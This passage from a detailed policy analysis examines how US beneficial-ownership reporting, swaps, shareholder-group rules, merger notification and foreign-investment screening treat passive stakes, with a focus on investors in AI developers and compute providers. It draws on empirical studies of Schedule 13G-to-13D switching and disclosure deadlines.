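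The fund first reported a 19.9% stake on Schedule 13G. It later reported 21.1% on Schedule 13D, though both reports covered the same 8,070,950 shares and warrants. In the later report, the fund gave 27 August 2026 as the date it passed 20%. Shareholders met that day, so they presumably approved the proposal.

The percentage rose because the fund could now use all its warrants. SEC rules treat the shares a holder can acquire as if they already existed, so they count both in the holding and in the company's total:

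8,070,950 ÷ 0.211 ≈ 38.25 million shares, including those from the warrants

38.25 million − 6.37 million ≈ 31.88 million shares without them

If the rest of the fund's holding was ordinary shares, it had 1,696,127 of them, or 5.3% of the company. With the cap in place, it could have exercised about 5.84 million of its 6.37 million warrants:

(1.70 + 5.84) ÷ (31.88 + 5.84) = 7.54 ÷ 37.72 ≈ 19.99%

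Removing the cap freed the last 0.53 million or so, and these added 1.1 percentage points.

The cap therefore hid very little. The first report disclosed the warrants, and the 19.9% stake it reported was nearly four times the share of votes the fund apparently had at that point. But the cap kept the fund just below the 20% ceiling for passive investors until the vote, which allowed it to use the short form. For those weeks, the market lacked the fuller account of purpose, funding and contracts that the long form requires.

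The switch does not show that the fund changed its mind either, since it still disclaimed any control purpose on the long form. The fund also could not have lifted the cap by itself, which is a reason to treat the cap as binding. By 30 September the fund listed 8.07 million SharonAI shares in a quarterly report of its holdings, according to Business Standard's *AI hedge fund back in market after near-collapse, bets on tech stocks* (2026). That suggests it had used the warrants by then.

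### Total return swaps

A total return swap pays its buyer the gains on a company's shares and charges the buyer for the losses, without giving the buyer the right to vote or acquire the shares. The other party, typically a bank, often buys the shares itself to cover what it may owe.

Suppose Calder owns 4.5% of Northmere and buys swaps on another 6% from a bank. It gains and loses as though it owned 10.5%, but it has votes on only 4.5% and has nothing to report. If the bank buys 6% of Northmere to protect itself, it may have to report that holding, but in its own name. Other shareholders would see a bank with a routine holding and would not learn about Calder.

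In three answers published in July 2026, SEC staff said that the buyer of a standard swap that settles only in cash does not become the beneficial owner of the underlying shares, including any that the bank buys to protect itself. They also said that entering into the swap is not, by itself, evidence of a scheme to evade the reporting rules. But a buyer who uses the swap to tell the bank how to vote its shares, or who arranges in advance to buy them, may count as the owner of those shares and have to report them.

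The staff also said that a scheme requires the buyer to know that the swap would create a false appearance that its interest was "economic alone", or to be reckless about this. They took their account of evasion from a 2008 letter from an SEC official to the judge in *CSX v. Children's Investment Fund*, so this part of the test is not new.

The argument for leaving ordinary swaps out is that the reporting rules are about control, and a swap gives its holder none. Counting every swap would produce many more reports from people with no votes, and the passive category was created mainly to reduce the number of irrelevant reports.

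A swap can turn into votes very quickly, which is a weakness in the staff's line. When Calder ends its swap, the bank no longer needs its 6% of Northmere and has good reason to sell, and Calder is an obvious buyer. If they agreed on the sale beforehand, Calder should have reported the shares from the date of that agreement. If each only expects the other to act in its own interest, there may be no agreement, and Calder could go from 4.5% to 10.5% in a day and then have five more business days to report. The staff's line follows the definition of beneficial ownership, but it leaves the SEC looking for an understanding that two experienced firms don't need to put in writing.

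A passive declaration matters more once the holder is above 5%. If Calder owned 6% of Northmere and had swaps on another 6%, it would have to describe the swaps on Schedule 13D but not on Schedule 13G. Its Schedule 13G would report its votes accurately but show only half of its economic exposure to Northmere.

Conversely, an investor can report 6% of the votes while having nothing to gain from the company doing well. This is possible because, according to staff, short selling (selling borrowed shares in the hope that the price will fall) does not normally reduce beneficial ownership.

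### Holders who act together

If two unconnected funds each own 4% of Northmere, neither has to report. If they agree to buy, hold, vote or sell their shares together, US law treats them as one person with 8%, and the group must report. This applies even if they have no written contract, which makes undeclared groups hard to detect.

SEC staff give an example of a group formed without any agreement on how to vote. Several large shareholders hire one adviser to persuade a company to change or abandon a rights offering, a sale of new shares to existing holders. Because they decided together to try to influence management, they must add up their shares and file Schedule 13D. Six funds with 1% of Northmere each would have to do the same if they jointly hired someone to stop the company from issuing new shares to pay for chips.

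Shareholders who promise to vote for one another's board candidates also form a group, but this does not automatically make each member the owner of all the group's shares. Suppose three early investors in Ostrin each own 4% after it lists, 12% in total, and agree to vote for a director whom one of them will choose. The investor who chooses the director may count as the beneficial owner of all 12% if the agreement lets it direct the others' votes. The other two would each still own 4%.

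In November 2026 the staff dealt with a common type of financing in which several investors negotiate together to buy securities from a company. The investors may discuss the terms among themselves and use the same lawyer or a lead investor to bargain for them. This does not by itself make them a group, provided that:

- each investor decides independently whether to take part, for its own reasons;
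- each signs the contract for itself alone;
- the contract gives the investors no rights against one another over buying, holding, voting or selling the shares, and does not require them to act together.

Under this answer, five funds could negotiate jointly to buy 3% of Northmere each and report nothing, although they would own 15% between them. If they also agreed to vote against Northmere's chair, they would be a group and would have to disclose the full 15%. The answer covers only the joint negotiation, and the staff say that any other understanding between the funds needs its own analysis.

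This seems a reasonable place to draw the line. Investors who bargain together over a price want cheap shares, which need not mean they want control. Companies would also raise money more slowly if every joint negotiation risked creating a group. But people who have just spent weeks negotiating through the same lawyer have had plenty of chances to discuss how they will vote, and the contract need not mention it.

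Investors can also act together by putting money into a single partnership, which then buys the shares. The partnership must report if it passes 5%, but its backers could hope to stay anonymous. In July 2026 the staff considered a partnership formed to buy shares in one company and campaign for changes there, whose investors know the target before they pay. If the partnership has to file Schedule 13D, it must name those investors, because the form requires the names of parties who supplied money for the purchase. Naming only the people who run the partnership is not enough, because the staff read the form's instruction about partners and directors as adding to the list of people the filer must describe, not replacing it.

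The July answer concerns money raised for a campaign at a known company, so it does not cover a fund that raises money first and picks its target later. Situational Awareness, for example, reported that its fund had paid for the Core Scientific shares from working capital, and named no outside investors. Nothing in the July answer makes that improper. A single-campaign partnership that stops at 4.9% also names no investors, because it has no Schedule 13D to file.

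A report with several filers can also make a stake look larger than it is. Six filers signed the Core Scientific report: the adviser, three related entities, Aschenbrenner and the fund's co-manager, Carl Shulman. They stated that they were not a group, and each reported the same 17,682,918 shares. A database that added up their entries would show a stake of 34.7% instead of 5.8%.

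## How often do passive declarations prove wrong, and does earlier disclosure help?

Nobody knows how often passive declarations are false. Researchers can count how often a holder files the short form and later switches to the long one, which happens about 2% of the time. But some of those holders honestly changed their minds, and a holder who lied may never switch.

The evidence on earlier disclosure is better, but it consists of forecasts, because every sample described here ends before October 2023, when the SEC adopted its shorter deadlines. The forecasts suggest that shorter deadlines would save selling shareholders a modest amount and put only a few activist campaigns a year at risk.

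### How many holders switch forms

Giglia (2016), in *A Little Letter, a Big Difference*, looked for misuse of the short form, Schedule 13G, in about 300,000 Schedule 13D and 13G filings from January 2006 to early October 2014. After discarding amendments, Giglia searched each investor's filings on each company for a 13G followed by the long form, Schedule 13D. Of 73,819 initial 13Gs, 1,305 (1.8%) were followed by a switch to 13D.

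*Potential Activism and the Threat of Public Campaigns* (Payne-Mann, Stice-Lawrence and Wong, 2025) covers a longer period, from 1995 to September 2022, with 111,914 first short forms and 7,552 first long forms. Short-form holders who had filed a long form at another company in the previous three years switched to the long form 3.5% of the time, compared with 0.9% for the rest. Weighting the two rates by group size gives an overall rate of about 1.8%, the same as Giglia's.

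The rate for holders who certified as passive investors is probably higher, because both samples include institutions, which rarely switch. In 2021 passive investors filed 3,846 of the 8,676 initial short forms, according to the SEC's *Supplemental data and analysis on certain economic effects of proposed amendments* (2023), a memo by the agency's economists. If the mix was similar in Giglia's period and passive investors made all the switches, about 4% of them switched. Giglia's count also misses some later switches. The median switch took 306 days, but a holder who first filed in September 2014 had hardly any time to switch before the data ended.

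Some switches, however, have nothing to do with a change of purpose. The fund in the SharonAI case, for example, switched when it passed the 20% ceiling. A switch by an exempt investor also can't show that a certification was false, because the investor never made one.

### What a switch can reveal

Suppose Calder files a short form for 7% of Northmere in March and a long form in September. It may have planned a fight over the board from the start, or lost patience with the managers in August, and the two forms would look the same in either case. If Calder lied in March and then got what it wanted in private meetings, or gave up and sold, it would never file a long form, and its record would resemble an index fund's.

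How soon a holder switches from passive to active is weak evidence of whether the original declaration was dishonest. In Giglia's data, 107 switches came within 30 days and 328 within 120 days, while 271 took more than two years. Giglia reasons that early switches are more suspicious, because a holder with a secret plan needs only enough time to buy more shares. That seems right, but an honest investor might also switch early if, for example, the company publishes terrible results a month after the investor files.

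Repeated switches are more telling. Among investors with at least five short forms, forty switched more than a quarter of the time and seven more than half. One investor switched 21 times, out of 79 short forms. It is hard to believe that this investor never expected to switch when it filed a short form. Still, a fund may buy shares it likes and press for changes only where the company disappoints. Whether such a fund can certify that it is passive is a close question under the SEC's 1998 position on holders who might seek control.

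Giglia also looked for switches that seemed to benefit the holder. In 1,022 cases the holder had bought more shares between the two forms, and in 357 of those the share price was no higher at the switch than at the first filing. In 171 of the 357 (48%), the price then rose within three days. Giglia suggests that the market may have undervalued these companies because it did not know an activist was buying. But one would expect a share price to rise roughly that often over any three days, so the total is poor evidence of a hidden advantage. In one of the more striking individual cases, an investor raised its stake in a company from 7.6% to 19.99% in less than a year while the price fell from $7.01 to $6.25. Three days after the switch, the price was $7.16.

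A suspicious case can still be lawful. ESL, an investment firm controlled by Edward Lampert, filed a short form for its Sears shares in July 2004. Lampert also chaired Kmart, and in October he took part in talks to merge the two retailers. ESL moved to the long form only on the day the companies announced the deal. Sears shareholders sued, and a federal court found no violation, partly because Lampert had been negotiating for Kmart and not for ESL. Giglia says that misuse could be established only by examining the particular filings.

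### What short-form holders do

A legally passive holder can still affect a company. Payne-Mann and colleagues tried to find out how many do by comparing short-form holders who had recently filed a long form elsewhere with those who hadn't. The first group filed about a third of all short forms.

A study of 4,063 short forms used mobile-phone location data to count trips between the investor's office district and the company's headquarters district. Investors with an activist record made more trips than other short-form holders. The companies they held were also more likely to replace their chief executive within six months, but not more likely to replace directors. Over two years, their investments beat the expected return by 3%. Long-form holders' investments beat it by 23.1%, while the excess return for other short-form holders was not distinguishable from zero.

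Payne-Mann and colleagues conclude that managers respond to the threat of a public campaign. They also cite as evidence that these investors voted with management more often than other short-form holders did. This could mean that the two sides had already settled their differences in private, but it could also mean that the investors were content. The researchers could observe whether an investor's history would make a threat credible, but not whether the investor made one.

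The study connects its findings to the 2025 staff guidance on threats to vote against directors. Its classification depends on what an investor did at other companies, and 96.5% of the short forms in the suspect group never led to a switch, so the findings do not show that a third of short-form holders make such threats. The study also ends more than two years before the guidance, so it cannot measure how investors responded.

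Earlier researchers mostly treated the choice of form as a sign of real intent. In Christopher Clifford's 2008 study of US hedge funds, as summarised by Giglia, share prices beat the market by 3.39% around the long forms filed by activists and by 1.64% around the short forms filed by funds that declared themselves passive, between 1998 and 2005.

Edmans, Fang and Zur (2013), in *The Effect of Liquidity on Governance*, studied how liquidity, the ease of trading a share without moving its price, affects which form a hedge fund chooses. They used the US switch from pricing shares in fractions of a dollar to pricing them in cents as an outside change that made trading easier. Hedge funds were more likely to build large stakes in liquid companies, but also more likely to report them on the short form. In a summary of an early draft, Edmans, Fang and Zur (2011) offered two explanations: these funds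 had given up on improving the company, or they disciplined managers by being ready to sell. They favoured the second because prices rose after short forms were filed, especially in liquid companies, and because the pattern was stronger where managers' wealth depended on the share price.

*Liquidity and Governance* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, that easier trading harms governance on average because it makes large investors more likely to sell their shares than to intervene. The paper bases this on three outside changes in liquidity and four measures of activism.

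The price reaction is of little use for judging passive declarations. A rise after a short form may mean that investors expect managers to fear that the holder will sell, that they expect the holder to turn activist, or that they like to copy a successful fund.

### Losses to sellers

In March 2011 the law firm Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz petitioned the SEC to cut the deadline for long forms from ten days to one. Law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Robert Jackson replied that the SEC should look at the data first. With two finance professors, they then examined about 2,000 long forms that activist hedge funds filed between 1994 and 2007 (Bebchuk, Brav and colleagues, 2013, *Pre-Disclosure Accumulations by Activist Investors*).

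The petitioners argue that late disclosure takes money from people who sell before the report. Suppose Calder passes 5% of Northmere at $20 a share and keeps buying at that price until it reports, when the price rises to $22. Everyone who sold to Calder in the meantime missed $2 a share. Opponents reply that the price rose only because Calder invested. If an earlier deadline had deterred Calder, the same people would still have sold at $20. Late disclosure hurts the sellers only if Calder would have bought under either rule, and nobody can observe whether that is true of a particular sale.

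The SEC gave more attention to what it called informed bystanders, who learn or guess that an activist is buying and buy too. They did not do the activist's research, so the argument for rewarding that research does not obviously apply to them. Marco Di Maggio and colleagues, whom the SEC economists cite, found that in the ten days before the filing, the best clients of an activist's broker bought more of the target's shares than other institutions did.

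The economists estimated how much sellers lost by selling to bystanders before the filing. They took 2,371 long forms from 2011 to 2021 that seemed likely to involve activism, measured unusual trading by anyone other than the filer between the fifth day and the filing, and multiplied it by the price rise that the sellers missed. The total was about $93 million a year, which is probably too high because it counts all unusual trading as informed, and some buyers will have been reacting to the same news as the activist.

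SEC Commissioner Hester Peirce doubted that the agency should give these losses any weight and thought it had little evidence about bystanders, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Commissioner Peirce Declines to Support Final Rules on Beneficial Ownership* (2023). Bystanders may even be useful. Yu Ting Forester Wong, whom the economists also cite, linked their early buying to returns 5.5% to 8.4% higher over a campaign, perhaps because they go on to support the activist.

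The SEC estimated that Musk saved $150 million by reporting his Twitter stake late, more than this whole annual figure. But that saving came from missing the deadline, so it supports Bebchuk and colleagues' view that the SEC should enforce the existing deadline before shortening it. They found that hedge funds filed about 10% of their long forms late. For all filers in 2022, the SEC's adopting release in the Federal Register (2023) gives 29%. At least part of the gap has an innocent explanation. In the economists' data, people who bought on the open market filed late 11% of the time, compared with 34% for those who got most of their shares through mergers, pay awards or similar means, where the price had usually moved already.

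### Control without a premium

Buyers normally pay a premium for a controlling stake. Supporters of a shorter reporting window fear that an investor can avoid this premium by buying quietly until the report is due.

The stakes in the data are too small for that to happen often. The median activist hedge fund in Bebchuk and colleagues' sample disclosed a 6.3% stake. Bebchuk and colleagues also inferred from trading volumes that funds that waited the full ten days did most of their extra buying on the day they passed 5% and the day after. A one-day deadline would therefore have stopped much less of that buying than the petitioners assumed.

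The petitioners also claimed that faster trading had made the old window more dangerous. Institutional Investor's *SEC Tightens 13D Disclosure Rules* quotes Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, making a similar appeal to "our fast-paced markets". But Bebchuk and colleagues found no upward trend in stakes from 1994 to 2007, and the SEC accepted in its Federal Register release that average stakes did not change significantly between 1985 and 2018. The SEC's fallback argument was that investors now act on news faster and so gain more from getting it a few days earlier.

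A better reply is that activists no longer need a controlling stake, because they can own 6% of a company and persuade other shareholders to vote with them. The SEC considered this argument and found it unclear whether small stakes had become more powerful over time.

The short form leaves more room for quiet buying than the ten-day window did, because a passive investor can go to just under 20%. Short-form filers can also get privileges beyond lighter reporting. In 2013 the auction house Sotheby's adopted a poison pill that let short-form filers own up to 20% but long-form filers only 10%, and a Delaware court declined to block it. Under such a pill, an investor who admits to a control purpose loses half of their permitted stake. Bebchuk and colleagues worried that earlier disclosure gives managers more time to adopt a pill before an activist has finished buying.

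### The reward for activism

Opponents of earlier disclosure mainly argue that activists spend money finding badly run companies and can recover it only by buying shares before the price rises. If activists must report sooner, they will earn less and look for fewer such companies. Other shareholders would then gain less from activist campaigns, and managers everywhere would have less to fear. The hedge fund Elliott Management told the SEC that the agency's proposals, which also covered swaps, "would effectively smother activism".

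The SEC economists tested a deadline of five calendar days on the same 2,371 filings. About two-thirds of the filers had finished buying by that deadline.

| Share of stake bought by day five | Campaigns a year | Average return around the filing | Share of filer's paper gain from later purchases | Rise in companies' value, total a year | Sellers' losses to bystanders, total a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
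| All of it | 149 | 4.7% | 0% | $5.3 billion | $27 million |
| Less than all | 67 | 9.6% | 6.8% | $8.5 billion | $66 million |
| Less than 90% (included in the row above) | 17 | 14.0% | 15.0% | $2.4 billion | $32 million |
| Less than 75% (included in both rows above) | 4 | 12.4% | 21.0% | $810 million | $27 million |

Averaged over all 216 campaigns a year, shares bought after day five produced only about 2% of the filer's paper gain. This is hard to reconcile with Elliott's warning, at least about the deadline.

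The deadline is most likely to deter the four campaigns in the last row. If it deterred all of them, shareholders would forgo $810 million a year, and the saving to sellers would fall from $93 million to $66 million. On these figures, the deadline costs more than it saves if it deters more than about one-ninth of these campaigns, or roughly one every two years.

Both sides of that comparison may be overstated. The $93 million is a transfer from sellers to bystanders, so it bears more on fairness than on total wealth, and counting it in full overstates the case for the shorter deadline. The $810 million, which counts against the deadline, rests on the assumption that the campaigns caused the whole rise in price. Rui Albuquerque and colleagues attribute only 13% of the returns to good stock-picking, but other researchers, including Martijn Cremers and colleagues, think activists may largely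 pick companies that would have recovered anyway. Activists could also adapt by buying faster or accepting a smaller stake. The SEC finally chose five business days, which is normally seven calendar days, so the rule in force should affect fewer campaigns than the one the economists tested.

The case for the shorter window is reasonable but modest. It gets information to the market sooner and probably does little harm. The data show little evidence for either the petitioners' fears of secret takeovers or activist investors' fears that the shorter window would end activism.

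The case for earlier disclosure is weaker for passive holders. The SEC made them file sooner partly because some investors hide a control purpose on the short form. Peirce argued, in an excerpt from the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2023), that the agency should pursue those investors directly, and that few people want quick news of a truly passive stake unless they hope to trade ahead of the holder. She is right that a deadline cannot correct a false statement of purpose, since a holder willing to lie on day ten could also lie on day five. A shorter deadline does give the market the holder's name and the size of the stake sooner, which may be enough to make people suspicious of an investor with a long record of switching.

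### Would the findings hold for AI infrastructure?

A switch is hard to interpret because of the law rather than market conditions, so it is just as hard to interpret at data-centre and chip companies. The screening method should work for these companies too: a regulator could check whether a short-form holder in an AI company has recently filed long forms elsewhere, keeping in mind that the great majority of such holders never switch.

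The size of the gains and losses applies much less well to large owners of AI compute. Companies in the SEC economists' sample had an average market value of around $1 billion. Core Scientific was worth about $4.2 billion at the price Situational Awareness paid on 13 August 2025, and the largest owners of AI compute are worth hundreds of times more than Core Scientific was. Alon Brav and colleagues, whom the economists also cite, found that share prices rose by about 9% when activists targeted the smallest third of companies in their sample, but by only 2% to 3% when they targeted the rest.

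Quick buying may be easier in popular AI shares. Situational Awareness bought 1% of Core Scientific in a single day. At the average company in the economists' sample, 1% of the shares would be most of a normal day's trading. If such fast buying is typical of the AI sector, a deadline counted in days will protect sellers less in that sector, and the older finding that stakes stay small may not hold.

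Reactions to filings would also be harder to measure for AI companies. The economists compared each share with the whole US market over the weeks around a filing. AI shares often rise and fall together, so a jump after a chipmaker's results could be mistaken for a reaction to the filing. A study of AI companies would do better to compare them with one another.

Finally, most of this research concerns investors who profit when the share price rises. A cloud provider or chipmaker that owns part of an AI company may care more about selling it computing power or getting priority access to its data centres. Such a holder could value influence even if the shares did badly, so the argument that early disclosure removes the reward for finding badly run companies would hardly apply to it.

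## How do merger and foreign-investment rules treat passive stakes in AI companies?

US merger law and foreign-investment law define a passive stake differently from each other and from Schedule 13G, so an investor can be passive under one rule and not under another. Both laws also apply to private companies, whereas Schedules 13D and 13G cover only voting shares registered with the SEC.

Investors bought very large stakes in the leading AI developers while those companies were private. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, and OpenAI may follow, in 2027 at the earliest, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Until Anthropic published its listing documents, outsiders had to piece together who owned it. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Amazon did not disclose its percentage stake in Anthropic, which estimates put in the mid-to-high teens.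 Google's 14% stake became public only because Anthropic had submitted papers in an antitrust case against Google, according to a New York Times report quoted by the technology writer Siegler.

*Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic's final prospectus put Amazon's stake at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%, all in non-voting shares. Merger and foreign-investment filings give regulators this kind of information, but the public would not have learned of the stakes sooner from them, because officials keep the filings confidential.

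### The US merger exemption

The Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act of 1976 requires the parties to large acquisitions to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice, then wait before closing the deal. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in Hart-Scott-Rodino Merger Review* (2026) explains that this process lets the agencies challenge a deal while the companies are still separate. The duty to notify can arise once a buyer would hold more than $133.9 million of a company's voting shares, according to DLA Piper's *FTC announces 2026 HSR thresholds*.

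That is a tiny fraction of a large AI developer. Amazon's 1.94 billion Anthropic shares are 14.6% of the total, and the listing price was $83:

1.94 billion ÷ 0.146 ≈ 13.3 billion shares

13.3 billion × $83 ≈ $1.1 trillion

A $133.9 million holding would be about 0.012% of the company. Without an exemption, many ordinary funds would have to notify the government before buying voting shares in a company this large.

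The exemption covers shares bought "solely for the purpose of investment" if the buyer ends up with 10% or less of the voting shares, whatever their value. A buyer of 6% qualifies in the rule's first example, reproduced in LegalFix's *Acquisition solely for the purpose of investment*. Some institutional investors can hold up to 15%, according to Stinson's *FTC and DOJ Provide Critical Clarity on Passive Investment Rules*. The buyer must not intend to take part in the company's "basic business decisions", and the FTC puts the burden of proving this on the investor.

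Basic business decisions are a wider category than control. Suppose Calder owns 7% of Northmere and tries to persuade its managers to build their next data centre in Texas. Calder is trying to shape a basic business decision without seeking control, so it could lose the merger exemption and still be able to sign the passive certification. This fits the SEC staff's view that losing the exemption does not by itself end eligibility for Schedule 13G.

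The merger test is more lenient in another respect, because it applies to each purchase separately. An investor that becomes active after an exempt purchase does not have to notify the agencies about the shares it already owns, only about later purchases that pass a threshold. By contrast, a Schedule 13G filer that begins to seek control must switch forms even if it buys no more shares. An investor can also claim the merger exemption while planning to buy more than 10%. FTC staff have written that filing a notification to pass 10% can be consistent with an investment purpose.

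When the FTC introduced the rule in 1978, it listed conduct that could be inconsistent with an investment purpose, including nominating a director, asking other shareholders for their votes, and competing with the company. The last item matters in AI because many of the largest investors also sell their own models. A rival that bought 6% of an AI developer's voting shares would struggle to claim the exemption even if it never spoke to the managers.

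Non-voting shares fall outside the notification duty, so their buyers do not need an exemption. Convertible notes can postpone the duty. In the FTC's *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026), the two agencies said they were seeing more deals that remove a competitor without triggering a notification. Some used convertible securities, which may become reportable only on conversion, after the damage to competition has happened. Others combined a technology licence with hiring a company's key staff.

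In the same document, published in March 2026, the agencies said they were considering narrowing the investment exemption by stating outright that it does not cover an investor who uses its shares to influence a company's competitive decisions, including policies that may affect "prices, quality, or output". The FTC linked the proposal to a lawsuit in which Texas and other states accuse BlackRock and other index managers of using their shares in coal companies to reduce output. In 2025 the agencies had said that ordinary engagement on corporate governance was consistent with passive investment, so they seem to be targeting pressure over business policy.

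The narrower wording could catch an investor who urged an AI developer to raise prices, or to delay a model for safety reasons, since a delay affects output.

MFA, a trade association for investment funds, asked the agencies for the opposite change, an exemption for every purchase that leaves the buyer with 10% or less, whatever the buyer intends (MFA, 2026). That rule would be far easier to apply, but it would let a direct competitor buy 10% of an AI developer, with votes and perhaps a board seat, without notifying the agencies. For a company of Anthropic's size, 10% is worth about $110 billion. A sensible compromise would be to drop the intention test only for investors that neither compete with the company nor do much business with it.

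The FTC told a court that it expected to propose a new rule on merger filings by the end of 2026, according to Mondaq's *The HSR Rollercoaster* (2026). National Law Review's *Companies Affected by Massive Mergers* reports that a federal court struck down the previous expansion of the filing form in February and that the government's appeal is on hold until 31 December. None of this has changed the investment exemption.

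### The US foreign-investment test

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies, reviews foreign investments for national security risks. It can impose conditions on a deal or recommend that the president block it. It has no power over American investors such as Amazon.

CFIUS can review any deal that gives a foreign investor control of a US business. A purchase of 10% or less of the votes is not such a deal if the investor holds the stake solely for passive investment and does nothing inconsistent with that purpose. The regulation, which CustomsMobile reproduces, gives the example of a foreign company whose purchase of a voting interest is not passive because it also negotiates the right to appoint one director.

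Since 2020 CFIUS has also been able to review some investments that bring no control at all. These are investments in businesses that work with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. An investment in such a business is open to review if it gives the foreign investor any of the following:

- access to important technical information that is not public;
- a seat on the board, an observer's seat, or the right to nominate someone to either;
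- a part in substantive decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data, other than by voting shares.

Foreign-investment review has no minimum stake. A foreign fund with 0.5% of an AI laboratory and an observer's seat could face review, while one with 9%, no seat and access only to the quarterly accounts might not. An AI laboratory will often count as a sensitive business, depending on which of its technologies need export licences and what data it keeps about its users.

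This test is easier to apply than the merger exemption because an official can read the investment contract to see what rights it grants. But it doesn't cover informal access. An investor's engineers may learn a lot about a laboratory's models by helping to run them on the investor's chips, and the contract may not mention that work.

### Rules in the UK and the EU

UK merger law has no exemption for passive investors. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can investigate when one company gains "material influence" over another's policy, provided the deal also meets a test of UK turnover or market share. Under CMA guidance, a stake with more than 25% of the votes is likely to give material influence, and the CMA may examine stakes of 15% or occasionally less. It also considers board representation and commercial agreements, so a contract to supply computing power can count as evidence.

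The UK screens deals by both British and foreign buyers for security risks under the National Security and Investment Act 2021. Buyers need approval before they take more than 25% of the shares or votes in a company that does certain kinds of work in 17 sensitive sectors, including AI. A buyer who gives up the votes still needs approval to take more than 25% of the shares. Below that level, the government can still call in a deal for review if it gives the buyer material influence over the company.

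EU merger law applies only when a buyer gains control, meaning decisive influence over the company, so most minority stakes fall outside it. Member states are mainly responsible for screening foreign investors, and they set their own thresholds. Germany, for example, requires buyers from outside the EU to notify the government when they acquire 20% of the votes in certain AI companies. The EU's 2019 regulation, which coordinates national screening, excludes portfolio investment, where the buyer wants a financial return and no say in management. EU negotiators agreed in December 2025 on a replacement that will require every member state to screen investments in sensitive technologies, including some AI, but it does not apply yet.

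### One investor under seven sets of rules

Suppose Ostrin, the AI developer from earlier examples, is a private US company with business in Britain and Germany. Verrick, a cloud company based in Singapore, owns 9% of Ostrin in non-voting shares. Its board observer can attend Ostrin's board meetings and read the papers but cannot vote. Ostrin has also agreed to buy $20 billion of computing from Verrick over five years.

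| Rules | Result for Verrick | Deciding facts |
|---|---|---|
| US share reporting (Schedules 13D and 13G) | No report | Ostrin's shares are unregistered, and Verrick's have no vote |
| US merger notification | No notification | Verrick's shares have no vote |
| US foreign-investment review | Open to review if Ostrin is a sensitive business | The observer's seat |
| UK merger control | Open to investigation if Verrick has material influence and the deal meets the turnover or market-share test | The seat and the compute contract are both evidence of influence |
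| UK security screening | No compulsory notification, though the government may call the deal in | The stake is below 25%, but Verrick may have material influence |
| EU merger control | Probably no notification | Verrick does not appear to have control |
| German foreign-investment screening | No compulsory notification | Verrick has less than 20% of the votes |

If Verrick gave up its observer's seat and received no technical information, CFIUS probably could not review the stake. If Verrick's shares had votes, its 9% stake would be within the limit for the US merger exemption, but Verrick would have trouble showing that it had no interest in business decisions while it listened to board discussions.

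The compute contract matters directly only under the two British regimes, where it counts only as evidence of influence. Yet it may well be Verrick's main source of power over Ostrin, because an AI developer needs chips to train a model but can ignore an observer's opinions.

### Influence through compute contracts

In January 2025 FTC staff published a report on three partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. It drew on documents the agency had legally required all five companies to provide. The staff found that the cloud companies had received large equity stakes or rights to a share of revenue, and some consultation and exclusivity rights. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their investor's cloud services, and the investors could get sensitive technical and business information. The staff warned that the deals could make it harder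 for developers to change suppliers and for rivals to get computing power, but they did not conclude that any partnership was illegal.

The CMA considered the same three partnerships and opened no full investigation. In September 2024 it decided that Amazon's deal with Anthropic did not meet the UK turnover or market-share tests, so it did not have to decide whether Amazon had material influence. Two months later it decided that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. In March 2025 it found that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not since gained control. UK law allows a new review only when the level of influence rises.

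The CMA's Microsoft decision is the best evidence that a holder can have influence without votes. Microsoft had no voting seat on OpenAI's board and had given up its observer seat in July 2024. Its influence came largely from money and computing power, and the CMA thought it relevant that OpenAI had recently become less dependent on Microsoft for computing. In the Google decision, however, a large investment combined with a cloud contract was not enough to establish influence. An important factor seems to be how easily the developer could get its computing elsewhere.

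These decisions are now old by the industry's standards, and the contracts have since grown. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033 (about $16.5 billion a year) and at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years (about $11 billion a year), and it must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic's commitment to Google is almost four times the $33 billion Google has invested in it, and its commitment to Amazon is about six times Amazon's $18 billion investment.

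A customer that must pay in any case cannot credibly threaten to leave. Anthropic also warned investors that the cloud companies might prioritize their own computing needs or those of other customers. Anthropic depends on these companies for sales too. Purchases through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's marketplaces brought in about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, and the arrangements let those companies see its prices. Lina Khan, who opened the FTC inquiry as the agency's chair, said during the week of the listing that such stakes create deep conflicts of interest.

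Two considerations weigh against equating these contracts with control. Anthropic has nearly $900 billion of total computing commitments, according to *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026), so Amazon and Google account for only about a quarter. Having several suppliers reduces each one's leverage. The stakes also give the suppliers a strong reason to treat Anthropic well. Amazon's stake was worth about $161 billion at the listing price, and withholding chips from Anthropic would put that value at risk.

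Still, Amazon and Google probably have some influence over Anthropic that a regulator would miss by looking only at votes. A fairly simple fix would be for disclosure rules to require a large shareholder to report its main supply contracts with the company alongside its shares. Schedule 13D already requires disclosure of contracts that relate to the shares, but that does not necessarily include an ordinary cloud agreement.

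### Other corporate and government stakes

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft's stake was about 27%, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. OpenAI has since raised more money, which will have reduced Microsoft's percentage. A voting stake of 27% is too large for the US merger exemption, even if the holder is passive. But the US rule counts only shares that can vote for directors, and OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints the board, so Microsoft's stake may not have counted as a voting stake. The UK security law counts shares, so the stake would have passed its 25% trigger if OpenAI did the relevant kind of work in Britain.

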